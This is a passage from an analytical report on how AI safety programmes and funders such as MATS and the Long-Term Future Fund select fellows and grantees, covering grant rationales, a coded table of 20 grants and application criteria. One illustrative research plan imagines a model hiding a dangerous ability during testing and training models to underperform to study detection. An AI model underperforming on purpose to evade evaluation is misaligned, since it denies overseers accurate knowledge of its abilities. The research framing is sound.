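The names make it easier to guess which agendas the advisors favour. They also show that advisors can be judging agendas while seeking fellows for their own. MATS ignored any rating an advisor gave themselves, but it keeps individual ratings private, so outsiders can't tell why a particular agenda wasn't selected. Competition among prospective mentors remained stiff for summer 2025, when MATS received 115 mentor applications and had 57 mentors for 98 fellows.

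MATS has since centralised its review of applicants. According to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, an analysis of its selection process, each stream reviewed its own applicants in the seventh and eighth cohorts. MATS added some central review in the ninth and fully centralised the process in the tenth, in summer 2026. The duties in its job advert *Program Talent Manager* (2026) include managing reviewers and preparing shortlists. Central review can save mentors a lot of reading, but it may also screen out an unusual applicant whom one mentor would have been keen to take.

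### Views that come later

Many people form their views on AI safety by doing the research, so a programme that requires such views at entry may turn them away too early. Thomas Larsen, a former fellow, says in a testimonial for MATS that without the programme he would have kept studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, "because I liked math". He had no "inside view", or independent view, to guide him. He now works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, where much of the job is having such views. MATS chose which testimonials to publish, though, and one success can't show how often this happens.

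The way yams and colleagues describe iterators fits Larsen's story. Early on, iterators may work on something simply because they have heard it is useful, and they become more discerning as they run more experiments. Connectors also need time, because they develop their ideas by reading widely and arguing with other researchers. Newcomers may have trouble finding researchers worth arguing with until a fellowship puts them in the same office.

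Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS's selection doesn't much emphasise broad knowledge of the field, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it. He called this a possible weakness if MATS doesn't then help fellows acquire that knowledge. A fellow who starts without it, he warned, may realise halfway through a project that they don't know how their work fits into anything or how to choose an original direction. MATS has tried to teach some of this knowledge. In 2023, MATS said its curriculum covered identifying threat models, which are accounts of how AI could come to cause serious harm.

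MATS has also required fellows, including any admitted mainly for their coding, to explain in writing partway through the program why their work matters. Its call for summer 2025 applications (MATS, 2025) describes a Research Plan that sets out a threat model or risk factor, a theory of change and the planned research. For example, a fellow might describe a model that hides a dangerous ability during testing, argue that a better test would lead its developer to delay release, and propose training models to underperform to see which tests catch them.

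However, the plan may not reflect the fellow's own view. Mentors vary in how much they influence the choice of project, and a fellow with a very directive mentor could write a good plan by repeating the mentor's reasons.

MATS also has double-blind reviewers read the Research Plan when it decides who continues into the extension. They can judge the argument without being swayed by a famous mentor's name, while the mentor's endorsement can reflect how the fellow works. By then, MATS expects fellows to work with "high autonomy". About 60% of all the time that fellows spend at MATS comes after this check, in the extension.

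Still, the check screens out far fewer people than admission does. In recent cohorts, MATS has accepted roughly 80% of fellows who applied for the extension. At a 7% acceptance rate, 930 of every 1,000 applicants to streams don't get in. If all 70 fellows later apply for the extension, only about 14 are turned down. Applicants rejected because they did badly on the coding test never get to write a Research Plan, even if theirs would have been excellent.

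Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 said that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether a researcher is truly independent or does well only under close supervision. They wanted longer evaluations, though some also suggested four-week trials that would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. This distinction matters most for future leaders. Kidd has written that leadership and independent roles benefit greatly from deep *mission alignment*, selectors' term for an applicant's commitment to reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

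Some fellows go on to set agendas. MATS credits its fellows with helping to develop several, including developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Kidd names Jesse Hoogland, who later founded the research organisation Timaeus, as a connector who came through the programme. yams and colleagues thought MATS should be more like a residency than a bootcamp for people like this, and warned against putting too much weight on their short-term output. A fellow who spends ten weeks questioning the mentor's assumptions may learn a great deal but submit a weaker plan than one who accepted them from the start.

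## What published grant reports say decided the money

The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, published its managers' reasons for many of its grants, including some to people new to AI safety. In its April 2019 report, the fund recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 after a mix of independent voting and discussion (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation.

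Oliver Habryka wrote the longest explanations in the published grant reports. He acknowledged that there were more publicly defensible arguments for some of his grants, but said he had tried to explain "the actual models that drove my decisions" and his biggest hesitations. His explanations are therefore better evidence of why he made the grants than an announcement that gives only the case in favour.

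### Alex Turner and Vanessa Kosoy

In 2019 Alex Turner was a third-year PhD student in computer science who supported himself with a teaching assistantship. He asked for money to spend more time on alignment research, and the fund recommended $30,000. The previous summer he had worked on impact measures, which quantify how much an AI system changes its surroundings. The hope is that a system built to make as many paperclips as possible, but with a limit on its impact, would make only a few thousand.

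Habryka liked how Turner had entered AI safety and wanted many other people to enter it the same way. Turner had read many maths textbooks, reviewed them on the forum LessWrong and asked early on what else he should study. He had started thinking about solutions to parts of the alignment problem long before he had covered the background that people often call essential. He also wrote up his ideas clearly, asked for feedback and soon made original contributions, including work with DeepMind's safety team.

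But Habryka considered Turner's research direction, impact measures, "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems, and various other researchers had told him the same. He asked readers to treat the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process, not of the research direction.

Habryka talked with other researchers whose judgment he trusted, and they were excited about impact measures. Without their endorsement, he thought he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not for as much money. He would have worried that it would draw attention away from better approaches and bring some dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. He said he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own opinion on this question, so he mostly deferred to theirs.

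Turner's independence won him a keen supporter, but he probably would have received less than $30,000, or nothing, if no researcher Habryka trusted had also liked his idea. Such approval is a looser requirement than mentor fit, because those researchers didn't have to supervise Turner or want him on their own projects. His plan to work on two topics from the published agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) may also have helped.

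Turner received a third grant in 2021. According to the May 2021 report from EA Funds, Habryka did little new investigation and mostly repeated his earlier reasoning. By September 2020, Turner's work had made Habryka more open to impact measures, though he was still sceptical. He had also come to think that funding a promising approach that many people doubt, like this one, is usually more valuable than funding one they already know to be good, because fewer people would pursue it otherwise.

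Vanessa Kosoy's grant depended even more on other people's opinions. She received $100,000 to develop a mathematical theory of advanced AI and how to align it, based on her own research agenda. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), Habryka wrote that he hadn't had the chance to understand the agenda fully and had relied mainly on references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought the agenda was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising direction in the field.

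Kosoy was as independent a thinker as anyone the fund supported, and Habryka, the manager who championed her, couldn't fully assess her agenda. He did know some of her other research and her many critiques of other people's work, and he had found both useful. He was more excited about this grant than any other in the round.

### What Alex Zhu learned in conversation

Another manager, Alex Zhu, relied much more on his own judgment. The April 2019 report includes three grants of $30,000 that he championed. All three were for what he called "deconfusion research", which tries to clarify the basic concepts people use to think about AI safety.

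Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to study how living things and ecosystems cope with change and apply the lessons to AI systems that have to explore safely. Anand Srinivasan wanted a way to prove what an AI system could and couldn't represent internally. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo can only represent positions on a Go board, so it can't plan a takeover. David Girardo wanted to use several branches of mathematics and theoretical neuroscience to find the building blocks of abstract concepts.

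Zhu justified all three grants in nearly the same words. He thought the grantees' research directions were promising, or very promising in Girardo's case, and he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked to each of them. Girardo also had a recommendation from a MIRI researcher. Zhu listed no doubts about any of the three and said researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of their work.

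Of the fund's published reasons, these come closest to selecting people purely for their own views. The senior researchers MATS interviewed in 2024 also favoured long conversations, but with several experts, whereas Zhu described only his own conversations. Few newcomers can talk repeatedly with a grantmaker before they apply.

Zhu had known one of the three, Srinivasan, particularly well. They had founded a software company together, and Srinivasan had been its chief technology officer. Zhu disclosed this when he described Srinivasan's career, but didn't discuss whether it might have affected his judgment. In the same report, Habryka recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman and gave the fact that they lived in the same group house as one of his reasons for hesitating.

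In December 2020, Jonas Vollmer, who by then ran EA Funds, answered donors' questions on behalf of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020). He wrote that, in his opinion, some of the April 2019 grants weren't good, and that some of the public criticism had been correct. He declined to say which grants he meant, so we can't assume that Zhu's was one of them. He also recalled a case from 2019 in which the fund might not have handled a conflict of interest well. By 2021, some published grant explanations began by listing the managers who had stayed out of the vote.

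### Grants to study, find a job or join a mentor

Managers often cared less about an applicant's ideas when the applicant would be working with others. Tegan McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, when she applied in 2019 to research questions such as whether AI is developing abilities in the same order as evolution did. Habryka recommended $30,000, mainly to give her time to find the right role. He argued that it is easier to help someone who has already proved trustworthy and skilled find a new place than to bring in an outsider, who might need a few years to get to that point. He also didn't want her to have to take a job just for the income.

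Habryka had read a little of McCaslin's research and liked it, but he said this wasn't why he recommended the grant. If she asked for more money to work alone, he would want to read much more and understand how she chose her questions.

McCaslin received her third grant, for $80,401, in 2021, mainly because of her research. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, had read or skimmed her two reports and thought she had chosen ambitious questions that others neglected. Her first grant was based on her standing in the community, so someone without it might never have had the chance to show the judgment that earned her the third.

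Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and fund manager, set a high bar for funding long periods of independent work because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. But in 2021 he supported a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, who later ran Refine. Gleave found Shimi's direction promising and was reassured that Shimi had research experience from a PhD and was looking for a job in an organisation. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI and a guest manager of the fund, was already giving Shimi about an hour of informal mentoring a week, roughly what MATS fellows can expect from their mentors.

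Hubinger championed two grants for the same project, and comparing them can show how much the applicant mattered. In the May 2021 report, he supported $3,273 for David Reber to work with Michael Cohen on a demonstration of an unusually cautious AI agent. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project because he suspected that the agent's theoretical guarantees would fail in modern AI systems. But Cohen had a good record, and Hubinger wanted to give such researchers "a sort of tenure", where the fund would support their work even when its managers weren't convinced by it.

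Reber later stopped working with Cohen, and James Bernardi took his place. According to *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), Hubinger then supported a $28,320 grant to Bernardi and referred readers to his earlier reasons. Hubinger noted Bernardi's solid engineering background but otherwise preferred to let Cohen choose his own collaborators. This closely resembles how MATS selects fellows, except that the money came from a fund known for supporting independent researchers.

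Similarly, Aysajan Eziz received $45,000 for a nine-month apprenticeship with John Wentworth, an independent researcher the fund had supported before. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues write in *Long-Term Future Fund*, their recommendations for December 2021, that Habryka had little information about Eziz but was excited about more people working with Wentworth.

Some study grants required even less. Hubinger supported a $27,645 grant for Andrei Alexandru to take a master's degree in machine learning, although Alexandru was not yet very knowledgeable or experienced. Hubinger generally favoured applicants who were committed to AI safety and wanted to gain technical skills, and he saw no strong sign that Alexandru would harm the field.

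The report for May 2023 to March 2024 describes a grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi towards a master's degree at Stanford, where he was working on technical methods to support AI governance. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that some managers were sceptical of his proposed research, but they didn't consider this critical for a grant meant to develop his skills. They compared him with MATS graduates close to the fund's cut-off. They thought he was more self-motivated than the median MATS graduate and better at finding strategic directions independently, though he might have less mentoring relevant to alignment. His independence outweighed the concern about mentoring, although his perfect grades, research internships and leadership of Stanford's AI alignment group also counted in his favour.

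In the same period, Joshua Clymer received $1,500 for computing for his first technical AI safety project. He wanted to test whether models that learn to follow instructions in one setting also follow them in very different ones. The managers liked the project because it was cheap and feasible and addressed an obvious difficulty.

### The reasons behind 20 grants

The table below covers 20 grants from six of the fund's reports. Each grant went to a different person, for AI safety research or for study or time that might lead to it. The grants span several years, managers and types, but they are not a random sample.

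A reason counts if the manager gave it in support of the grant, and one grant can have several. A fact about the applicant's past counts only if the manager treated it as a strength.

- **Ideas:** the manager thought the applicant's question or approach was promising.
- **Reasoning:** the manager praised the applicant's judgment or way of working, or learned from talking to them.
- **Track record:** the applicant's earlier research, study or work counted in their favour.
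- **Endorsement:** a researcher outside the fund thought well of the applicant or the project.
- **Mentor:** a more experienced researcher would guide the work.
- **Plan:** the manager thought the project was concrete and feasible.

| Grantee | Report | Amount | Reasons in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikhil Kunapuli | April 2019 | $30,000 | Ideas, reasoning |
| Anand Srinivasan | April 2019 | $30,000 | Ideas, reasoning |
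| David Girardo | April 2019 | $30,000 | Ideas, reasoning, endorsement |
| Alex Turner | April 2019 | $30,000 | Reasoning, track record, endorsement |
| Tegan McCaslin | April 2019 | $30,000 | Track record |
| Orpheus Lummis | April 2019 | $10,000 | Track record, endorsement |
| Vanessa Kosoy | November 2020 | $100,000 | Ideas, track record, endorsement |
| Lee Sharkey | November 2020 | $44,668 | Ideas, track record, endorsement |
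| Richard Ngo | November 2020 | Up to $150,000 | Ideas, track record |
| Adam Shimi | May 2021 | $60,000 | Ideas, track record, mentor |
| Amon Elders | May 2021 | $250,000 | Track record, mentor |
| David Reber | May 2021 | $3,273 | Endorsement, mentor |
| John Wentworth | May 2021 | $35,000 | Ideas, track record, endorsement |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | May 2021 | $2,491 | Ideas, reasoning |
| Nick Hay | July 2021 | $150,000 | Ideas, track record, mentor |
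| Andrei Alexandru | July 2021 | $27,645 | None of the six |
| James Bernardi | July 2021 | $28,320 | Track record, endorsement, mentor |
| Aysajan Eziz | December 2021 | $45,000 | Mentor |
| Gabriel Mukobi | 2023–24 | $40,680 | Reasoning, track record |
| Joshua Clymer | 2023–24 | $1,500 | Ideas, plan |

Track record appears as a reason 12 times, ideas 11, endorsement eight, reasoning and mentor six each, and plan once. Another reader might code a few grants differently, so the gap between track record and ideas is too small to mean anything. For instance, Asya Bergal, who handled Sharkey's application, expected him to benefit from his connections to academics, which could count as having a mentor.

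Managers praised the applicant's ideas or reasoning in 13 of the 20 cases. The other seven grants paid for study, for work with a more senior researcher or, in McCaslin's case, for time to find a role. So the fund looked for independent thinking in people who would set their own direction, but often did not require it when someone else would set the direction. Managers may have seen supervision as a partial substitute for judgment.

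But ideas alone rarely won a stranger a large grant. In 12 of the 20 cases, the manager cited an endorsement or a mentor. Only five of the 11 people praised for their ideas had neither: Kunapuli, Srinivasan, Ngo, Carauleanu and Clymer. Zhu already knew Kunapuli and Srinivasan from conversation. Ngo had worked at DeepMind and had written what Bergal considered the best explanation she knew of why advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. Carauleanu and Clymer received less than $2,500 each.

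Of the people in the table, Carauleanu comes closest to being an unknown person with a good idea. None of the managers knew much about him when he applied to study how altruism evolved in humans and what AI researchers might learn from it. Hubinger thought the proposal showed good research taste, and after talking to him considered him worth a chance. But Hubinger already had some experience with the person Carauleanu planned to work with.

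Six of the 20 grants, all for largely theoretical work, were also connected to MIRI. Its researchers were to judge the results of Zhu's three grants, they gave references for Kosoy and Wentworth, and one of them mentored Shimi. Applicants with theories that were unconventional by machine learning standards could get funded, but it helped if MIRI's researchers found their work interesting.

These reports are seriously limited because they cover only successful applicants. Many of the people the fund rejected may also have had promising ideas and good references, in which case neither would explain who got the money. In the second half of 2021, the fund accepted 54% of the applications that it didn't immediately reject, so many decisions may have been about whether an applicant was good enough rather than which of two good applicants to prefer.

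The published explanations are probably more favorable than the discussions behind them. In 2019 the manager most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the explanation, so a colleague's objections could easily go unmentioned. Managers also showed the explanations to grantees before publishing and may have left out some doubts about the person, though Habryka's frankness about Turner suggests that they included others.

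Eighteen of the 20 grants date from 2021 or earlier because the fund later explained its grants in less detail. In 2021 it made public reports optional for grantees. Bergal wrote in the December 2021 report that managers had limited time and were making more grants, so their explanations were getting shorter and most future grants would probably get one sentence. According to the 2023–24 report, 13 grantees who had received about $530,000 in total asked for no public report. The table is therefore much better evidence of how the fund chose people in its early years than towards the end.

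### Why managers kept asking other researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund valued independent views but asked established researchers what they thought of them. In its closing announcement, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund when it closed, explained part of the difficulty of judging such views. He said grantmakers rarely have "deep" models of an area, meaning a detailed understanding of how it works, unless they have many years of earlier experience in it. Without that understanding, they struggle to become confident in a promising idea that others overlook or consider low status. They also find it hard to change their minds quickly, partly because they have already made commitments to the community.

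The fund responded by using part-time managers, but its earlier reports suggest they had a milder version of the same problem. Habryka spent much of his time running LessWrong, which exposed him to a lot of alignment research, but he still didn't trust his own view of impact measures and hadn't fully understood Kosoy's agenda. Even a manager who knows one area well has to judge applications from many others.

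Hubinger, who did alignment research himself, was more willing to trust his own opinion. He found Wentworth's project very exciting, but would have funded Wentworth for his earlier work alone. He still cited two MIRI researchers who thought highly of Wentworth. Four of the six managers gave that application the maximum score.

When a manager asks around, the people they trust may share the assumptions that a newcomer is challenging. If four out of five established researchers think an idea is hopeless, they may have spotted a real flaw, or they may all have learned the field from the same few people. A manager who can't follow the research will struggle to tell which.

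As a partial safeguard, the fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were fairly neutral, on the theory that individual enthusiasm is better than consensus at finding occasional big successes. This helped Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people new to AI safety, get a $99,330 grant in 2023–24. One manager strongly supported the grant, two who looked closely weren't convinced it met the bar, and it passed in a vote.

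This works much like the S-Process, although a vote gives sceptics more power. It doesn't help an applicant who fails to excite any of the managers, and in Turner's case the enthusiastic manager wanted outside support before going ahead. In 2020 Gleave hoped to look back at grants that had divided the managers, to find out whether the fund should rely more on consensus. By 2023–24 the managers described backing the enthusiastic manager as their general policy, but they did not say whether anyone had done that review.

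### Should funders use written criteria?

Critics argue that AI safety funders evaluate applications too informally. They want funders to publish their goals, assign points to each one and score every application against them. Staff could still override the score if they explained why. Without written criteria, the critics argue, nobody can tell whether a grant serves the funder's goals or merely appealed to the person who read the application, and applicants have to guess what will count.

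Turner's application can illustrate how this might work, using invented numbers. Suppose the fund had offered up to 40 points for the research direction, 30 for reasoning and 30 for past work, and required a total of 60. Habryka might have given Turner 10, 28 and 20, a total of 58, and would then have had to reject him or justify an exception. If the researchers Habryka consulted had scored the direction and given it 30, Turner would have passed with 78. The criteria would have made Habryka's reasoning easier to check, but the result would still have depended on whose opinion of impact measures the fund used.

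The managers had addressed some of these issues before this criticism appeared, when donors to the Long-Term Future Fund asked in December 2020 how it evaluated grants. Gleave said that managers scored each application from −5 to +5, with 0 meaning no impact. He thought this provided much of the value of a detailed forecast.

Habryka was doubtful about forecasting the results of each grant. At LessWrong, he had found that a useful set of forecasts took at least five to ten hours to write, partly because people had trouble agreeing on what would count as success. One donor suggested that managers could write separate forecasts. Another participant proposed giving managers the easier task of predicting how excited a trusted outsider would be about the grant a year later.

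Gleave argued that many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation afterwards. The fund required progress reports and looked more closely at the work of anyone who applied for a renewal, but he wanted it to be more systematic. Habryka thought the fund was well suited to assessing individuals because its managers had wide networks and could quickly gather good references.

The point about time is reasonable. If a manager's time is worth $100 an hour, ten hours of forecasting would cost $1,000, which is a lot for Clymer's $1,500 grant but little for Kosoy's $100,000. The other answers are weaker. A score from −5 to +5 shows how much a manager likes a project, but not what they were looking for. Wide networks are a good source of references for people someone in the network already knows, but they help little with anyone else.

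The April 2019 report also supports the critics, surely unintentionally. Habryka distrusted his own opinion of Turner's research and wanted other people's, while Zhu thought well of Kunapuli's and Srinivasan's research and gave no outside opinion for either. Both approaches are defensible, but the outcome for an applicant with an unusual idea could depend on which manager took an interest. Habryka volunteered whom he had consulted and whether he would still recommend the grant without their support. The fund could have reduced the role of luck by asking every manager a few questions like these.

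## What application forms ask for

Applicants all answer the same questions on application forms, usually including some version of "how will this reduce risk from AI?", but selectors can want quite different things from the answer.

Suppose a funder believes that governments should agree to halt the most advanced AI development, and pays for research on how to detect cheating. Three people apply to study ways of monitoring AI chips. Ines took a course, was convinced by the case for a halt, and can explain every step of it, including the one she trusts least. Omar thinks a halt would fail, but he argues that the same monitoring could help rival countries trust each other enough to share safety tests, which the funder has never heard before. Priya shares the funder's fears and supports a halt as strongly as the funder does, but she can't explain how better monitoring would help bring one about.

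Ines and Omar both have independent views, and a funder who wants applicants to have reasons would choose one of them. One who wants original reasons would choose Omar, and one who mainly wants agreement would choose Ines or Priya. The three might look very similar on an application form, especially if Omar doesn't mention the halt and Priya has read the relevant blog posts.

### The criteria side by side

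The table below compares seven programmes, three of which this report hasn't yet introduced. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* support doctoral students who work on existential risk from AI. MIRI's Technical Governance Team planned an eight-week fellowship for 2026, with a stipend of $1,200 a week. SPAR matches newcomers with mentors who offer research projects, and its *Advice for applying* explains how mentors choose. "Not listed" means the organisation doesn't mention the item in its published criteria, though its form may include it.

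| Programme | Theory of change | Own project | Fit with mentor or agenda | Skills test | References | Commitment to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving career funding | Yes, for the career | Yes, own plan | No mentor needed | Not listed | Not listed | Deep engagement preferred |
| Transformative AI Fund | Not listed | Yes | Within the fund's scope | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
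| Anthropic Fellows Program | Not listed | No, mentors pitch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MATS | After admission | In some streams | Yes | Yes | Two | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute PhD fellowship | Yes | Yes | Within the institute's definition | Not listed | Advisors' confirmations | Yes, plus a pledge |
| MIRI governance fellowship | Not listed | Optional | Yes | Written questions | Not listed | Yes |
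| SPAR | In some answers | No | Yes | Up to each mentor | Not listed | Not listed |

Programmes that test applicants' skills usually supply the research question, while those that expect applicants to bring a plan tend to ask why that plan would help. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers similarly looked for independent thinking mainly in people who would set their own direction.

### Explaining how the work would help

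Coefficient Giving comes closest to asking applicants only for their reasoning. It looks for evidence that they have thought "in a critical and reasonably detailed manner" about how the career they want could reduce catastrophic risk, and it accepts that their plans may be uncertain or even unlikely to work out. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, along with a CV and academic transcripts. Staff may follow up with a short video interview.

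Standard reasons for working on AI safety seem to be enough to get funding. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft, decided to change careers after a BlueDot course persuaded her that AI safety was urgent. Coefficient Giving funded her master's degree in machine learning, and its account of the grant doesn't mention any theory of her own.

The word limit probably makes original reasons harder to present. If a theory of change has four steps and each takes 40 words to explain, a 250-word limit leaves the applicant 90 words to describe how they would use the money. Someone who wants to study interpretability can skip some of the steps because the reader already knows them, but an applicant with an unfamiliar theory has to explain them all and may have to hope for an interview.

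Other funders also prefer a theory of change but don't require one. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* lists a clear theory of change first among the factors its managers agree on, followed by track record. The managers will still fund a project with a vaguer case if they think it is good enough.

EA Funds has published much less about how its Transformative AI Fund chooses. It describes the size of the grants and the kinds of work it supports, from technical research to forecasting and advocacy, but doesn't list selection criteria. The form for the older Long-Term Future Fund gives some idea of what EA Funds has wanted to know. Elizabeth's *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023) quotes its question about a project's impact on the world, which also asked how applicants would know if they had succeeded and "what is the path to impact?". A copy of the questions on a Manifund test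 page, *private test 2024 may 15 1542* (2024), suggests that by May 2024 EA Funds was also asking how the project related to the fund's goals.

Elizabeth disliked the question about impact. She had applied to the fund for money to give nutrition tests to vegans in the effective altruism community. She thought the project was good, but describing its effect on the world made it feel "small and sad." She suggested that funders ask applicants why they think a project is good, and ask separately how it would reduce existential risk. A funder could then see the applicant's own reasons before finding out whether they match the funder's.

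One of the fund's grantmakers replied that most applicants seemed to think the question was just about what would happen if the project went ahead. Another commenter, who had been funded mostly by US government grants, thought not asking would be far worse. In their experience, those grants required no explicit reasoning about impact, so money went to whatever sounded like good work to people already doing something similar. This is a strong argument for asking about impact, but the question could still be split in two.

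The Future of Life Institute defines the research it funds partly by the applicant's reasons for doing it. Improving the general competence of AI systems, for example, counts as existential safety research only if the student has a coherent plan for using the results to minimise existential risk, so two students could propose the same experiment and only one would be eligible. The definition also includes arguing that existing lists of technical problems are misguided, which allows applicants to give original reasons.

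According to *Welcome to apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI*, current graduate students had to explain in a research statement how the money would enable such research. They could say that they had no other funding to continue it, or that the fellowship would let them switch to it. The institute also required confirmation from all of a student's advisors, or from just one professor if a first-year student hadn't yet settled on an advisor.

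The fellowship covers five years of tuition and fees, with $40,000 a year for living expenses at American, British and Canadian universities and $10,000 for research expenses. It is currently closed to applications. The last deadline was in November 2025, and the institute skipped the autumn 2026 round while it reconsiders the programme. It has given no date for reopening.

### Anthropic and technical ability

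Anthropic grouped its criteria for the first Fellows cohort, planned for March 2025, under "technical excellence" and "research potential". Applicants could show technical excellence through experience in machine learning or software engineering, a degree from a top programme, competition awards or open-source work. Anthropic counted previous research, programming ability and speed, and clear communication as evidence of research potential. It didn't list the ability to choose a good research question, though previous research might show this.

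In its first call, Anthropic welcomed people with "unique perspectives and experiences" and argued that safe AI development needs a diversity of perspectives. It may mostly have meant people's backgrounds rather than unusual opinions about AI risk, because it then said it was just as interested in people new to the field and encouraged applications from underrepresented groups.

In its advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic mentioned diverse perspectives only in a general passage about representation on its team. It wanted people who could "implement ideas quickly", were fluent in Python and were motivated by reducing catastrophic risk. In its first call, Anthropic had looked for people excited about doing safety research full-time after the fellowship. In 2026 it also looked for people interested in a full-time job at Anthropic.

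Projects have to follow the company's research priorities, so applicants don't need a theory of change to get started. Selection does end with a research discussion, though, after a reference check, technical assessments and interviews. An applicant with good ideas could impress someone in that discussion if they had already passed the technical tests.

### What MATS asks of everyone

MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates show clear mission alignment, a research record or competence relevant to their stream, and credible references. It wants people committed to reducing catastrophic risk, not just looking for "a general career in AI", and it expects them to know the main accounts of how AI could cause harm. MATS (2026) says an ideal applicant understands the field about as well as someone who has finished a BlueDot course. A course mostly teaches other people's arguments, so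 an applicant can meet this standard without having any original ideas about AI risk.

MATS told applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 to expect to write two answers of about 200 to 600 words each and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those on the empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI models, then faced one or two assessments of technical skill and research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Only applicants who passed could apply to particular streams. In 2025, MATS instead judged applications mainly on research experience and answers to mentors' own questions.

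MATS also forbids applicants from using language models for any part of the application unless a particular test or form allows it, and it monitors for violations. The rule makes sense if MATS wants written answers to show how applicants think.

MATS asks for two referees but contacts them only for some of the people who reach the second stage. Tom Barnes, a manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, said he wants references because he finds it difficult to verify applicants' claims without someone else to ask. His concern is reasonable, but asking for references puts newcomers who have worked alone at a disadvantage. MATS suggests that they publish their research and blog posts, partly to "cultivate strong references".

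Newcomers could once apply to MATS with their own research proposals instead of applying to a mentor, according to an older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* that gives dates for cohorts in 2025 and early 2026. MATS warned that this route was "likely to be more selective". It no longer mentions the option in its application instructions or in its answers to common questions for autumn 2026, so it has probably dropped it, and a newcomer with a proposal now has to find a stream that will take it.

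### How MATS streams differ

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, wants strong mathematicians who would be excited to work on a direction it has already described. The mentor and fellow choose a project together, based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction but leave fellows what MATS calls "significant tactical freedom", so a fellow might decide which attacks to include in a benchmark but not whether to build one.

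A biosecurity mentor in the same cohort gives fellows "wide latitude" to define their own project and is open to ideas the mentor hasn't thought of, but still has to agree that the project is useful and viable. Anthropic's mentors at MATS are somewhere in between, since they pitch projects but fellows can pitch too. Everyone has about a week to try things out before submitting their preferences.

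Mentors in one stream of MATS's strategy and forecasting track want "a polymath". They study what happens to power when machine minds can compete with humans, using tools such as public choice theory, which applies economics to political decisions. Their ideal fellow would be someone like Robin Hanson or David Friedman, both economists known for unorthodox ideas, but the quality they describe is breadth: skill with analytical tools and a wide knowledge of history and institutions. Such a person would surely have their own views, but would be working on a question the mentors had already chosen.

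The clearest demand for applicants' own views comes from a stream on gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose influence over the economy and government as AI takes over more of the work. Applicants either sharpen one of three suggested projects or propose another. The mentors expect fellows to arrive with "inner conviction" about where to start, and think the best work will come from people who follow their own research taste. But the starting point has to fit the stream's themes, and the mentors have to approve the project. An applicant convinced that gradual disempowerment is a distraction would have almost no chance of being accepted.

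Coefficient Giving's stream trains fellows to make grants for technical AI safety. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists good judgment, critical thinking, and "ownership and agency" among the skills that matter, along with a technical background. Fellows' tasks depend partly on "how strategic their takes are", and they have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker on the team. Much of the work is assessing other people's theories of change, so judgment is more useful than a theory of one's own, and an applicant who was certain that only one approach could work might be bad at it.

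SPAR's mentors also use their own criteria. SPAR advises people to apply for projects that match skills they already have, since a mentor may need an economist or someone who knows a particular programming tool. It also advises applicants who describe an experiment to explain how its results would advance AI safety. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. This difference is consistent with mentors wanting different things, although people who send more applications may also be more able or determined.

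### Commitment and agreement

Selectors often ask for commitment to reducing catastrophic risk, which isn't the same as agreement about how to reduce it. MIRI wanted fellows who "care deeply about existential risk" and could work alone for long stretches. Fellows could choose from a list of projects or design their own, as long as it related to the team's agenda. Several of MIRI's example projects concern an international agreement to halt AI development, such as how to monitor chip production under such an agreement. A fellow could do that project well without wanting a halt. But one of MIRI's main aims was to find people to hire, and it might be less keen to hire that fellow permanently.

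A member of MIRI's team wrote that the team often relies on open written questions, even in the first round of screening. A reader suggested telling applicants what the team is looking for, so that those who already know don't have an advantage. This would make screening fairer if the team wants a certain quality of reasoning, but if it wants a certain conclusion, applicants could write that conclusion whether or not they believed it.

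MATS can also end up selecting for agreement when it assesses mission alignment. In 2026, it scored applicants on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking, so an applicant could score badly despite having good arguments for a different ranking.

The Future of Life Institute requires anyone who accepts its PhD fellowship to confirm that they are "aware of" its assessment that moving on to certain AI companies, even to a safety team, is bad for humanity. The assessment covers companies that are racing to build AI at or beyond human level and aren't pushing for strong binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Fellows also agree that if they take a job at one of these companies within two years of finishing, they will donate half their gross pay, including stock, to a charity that both they and the institute find acceptable.

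A student can sign this pledge without sharing the institute's opinion, because it covers what they know and will do, not what they believe. It would still put off many people who think the best place to make AI safer is inside a leading company. But Anthropic looks for fellows who would like to work there afterwards, so someone with a well-reasoned plan to join its safety team could be an ideal applicant for its fellowship and have good reason not to apply for the institute's.

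## What selection data from one large fellowship show

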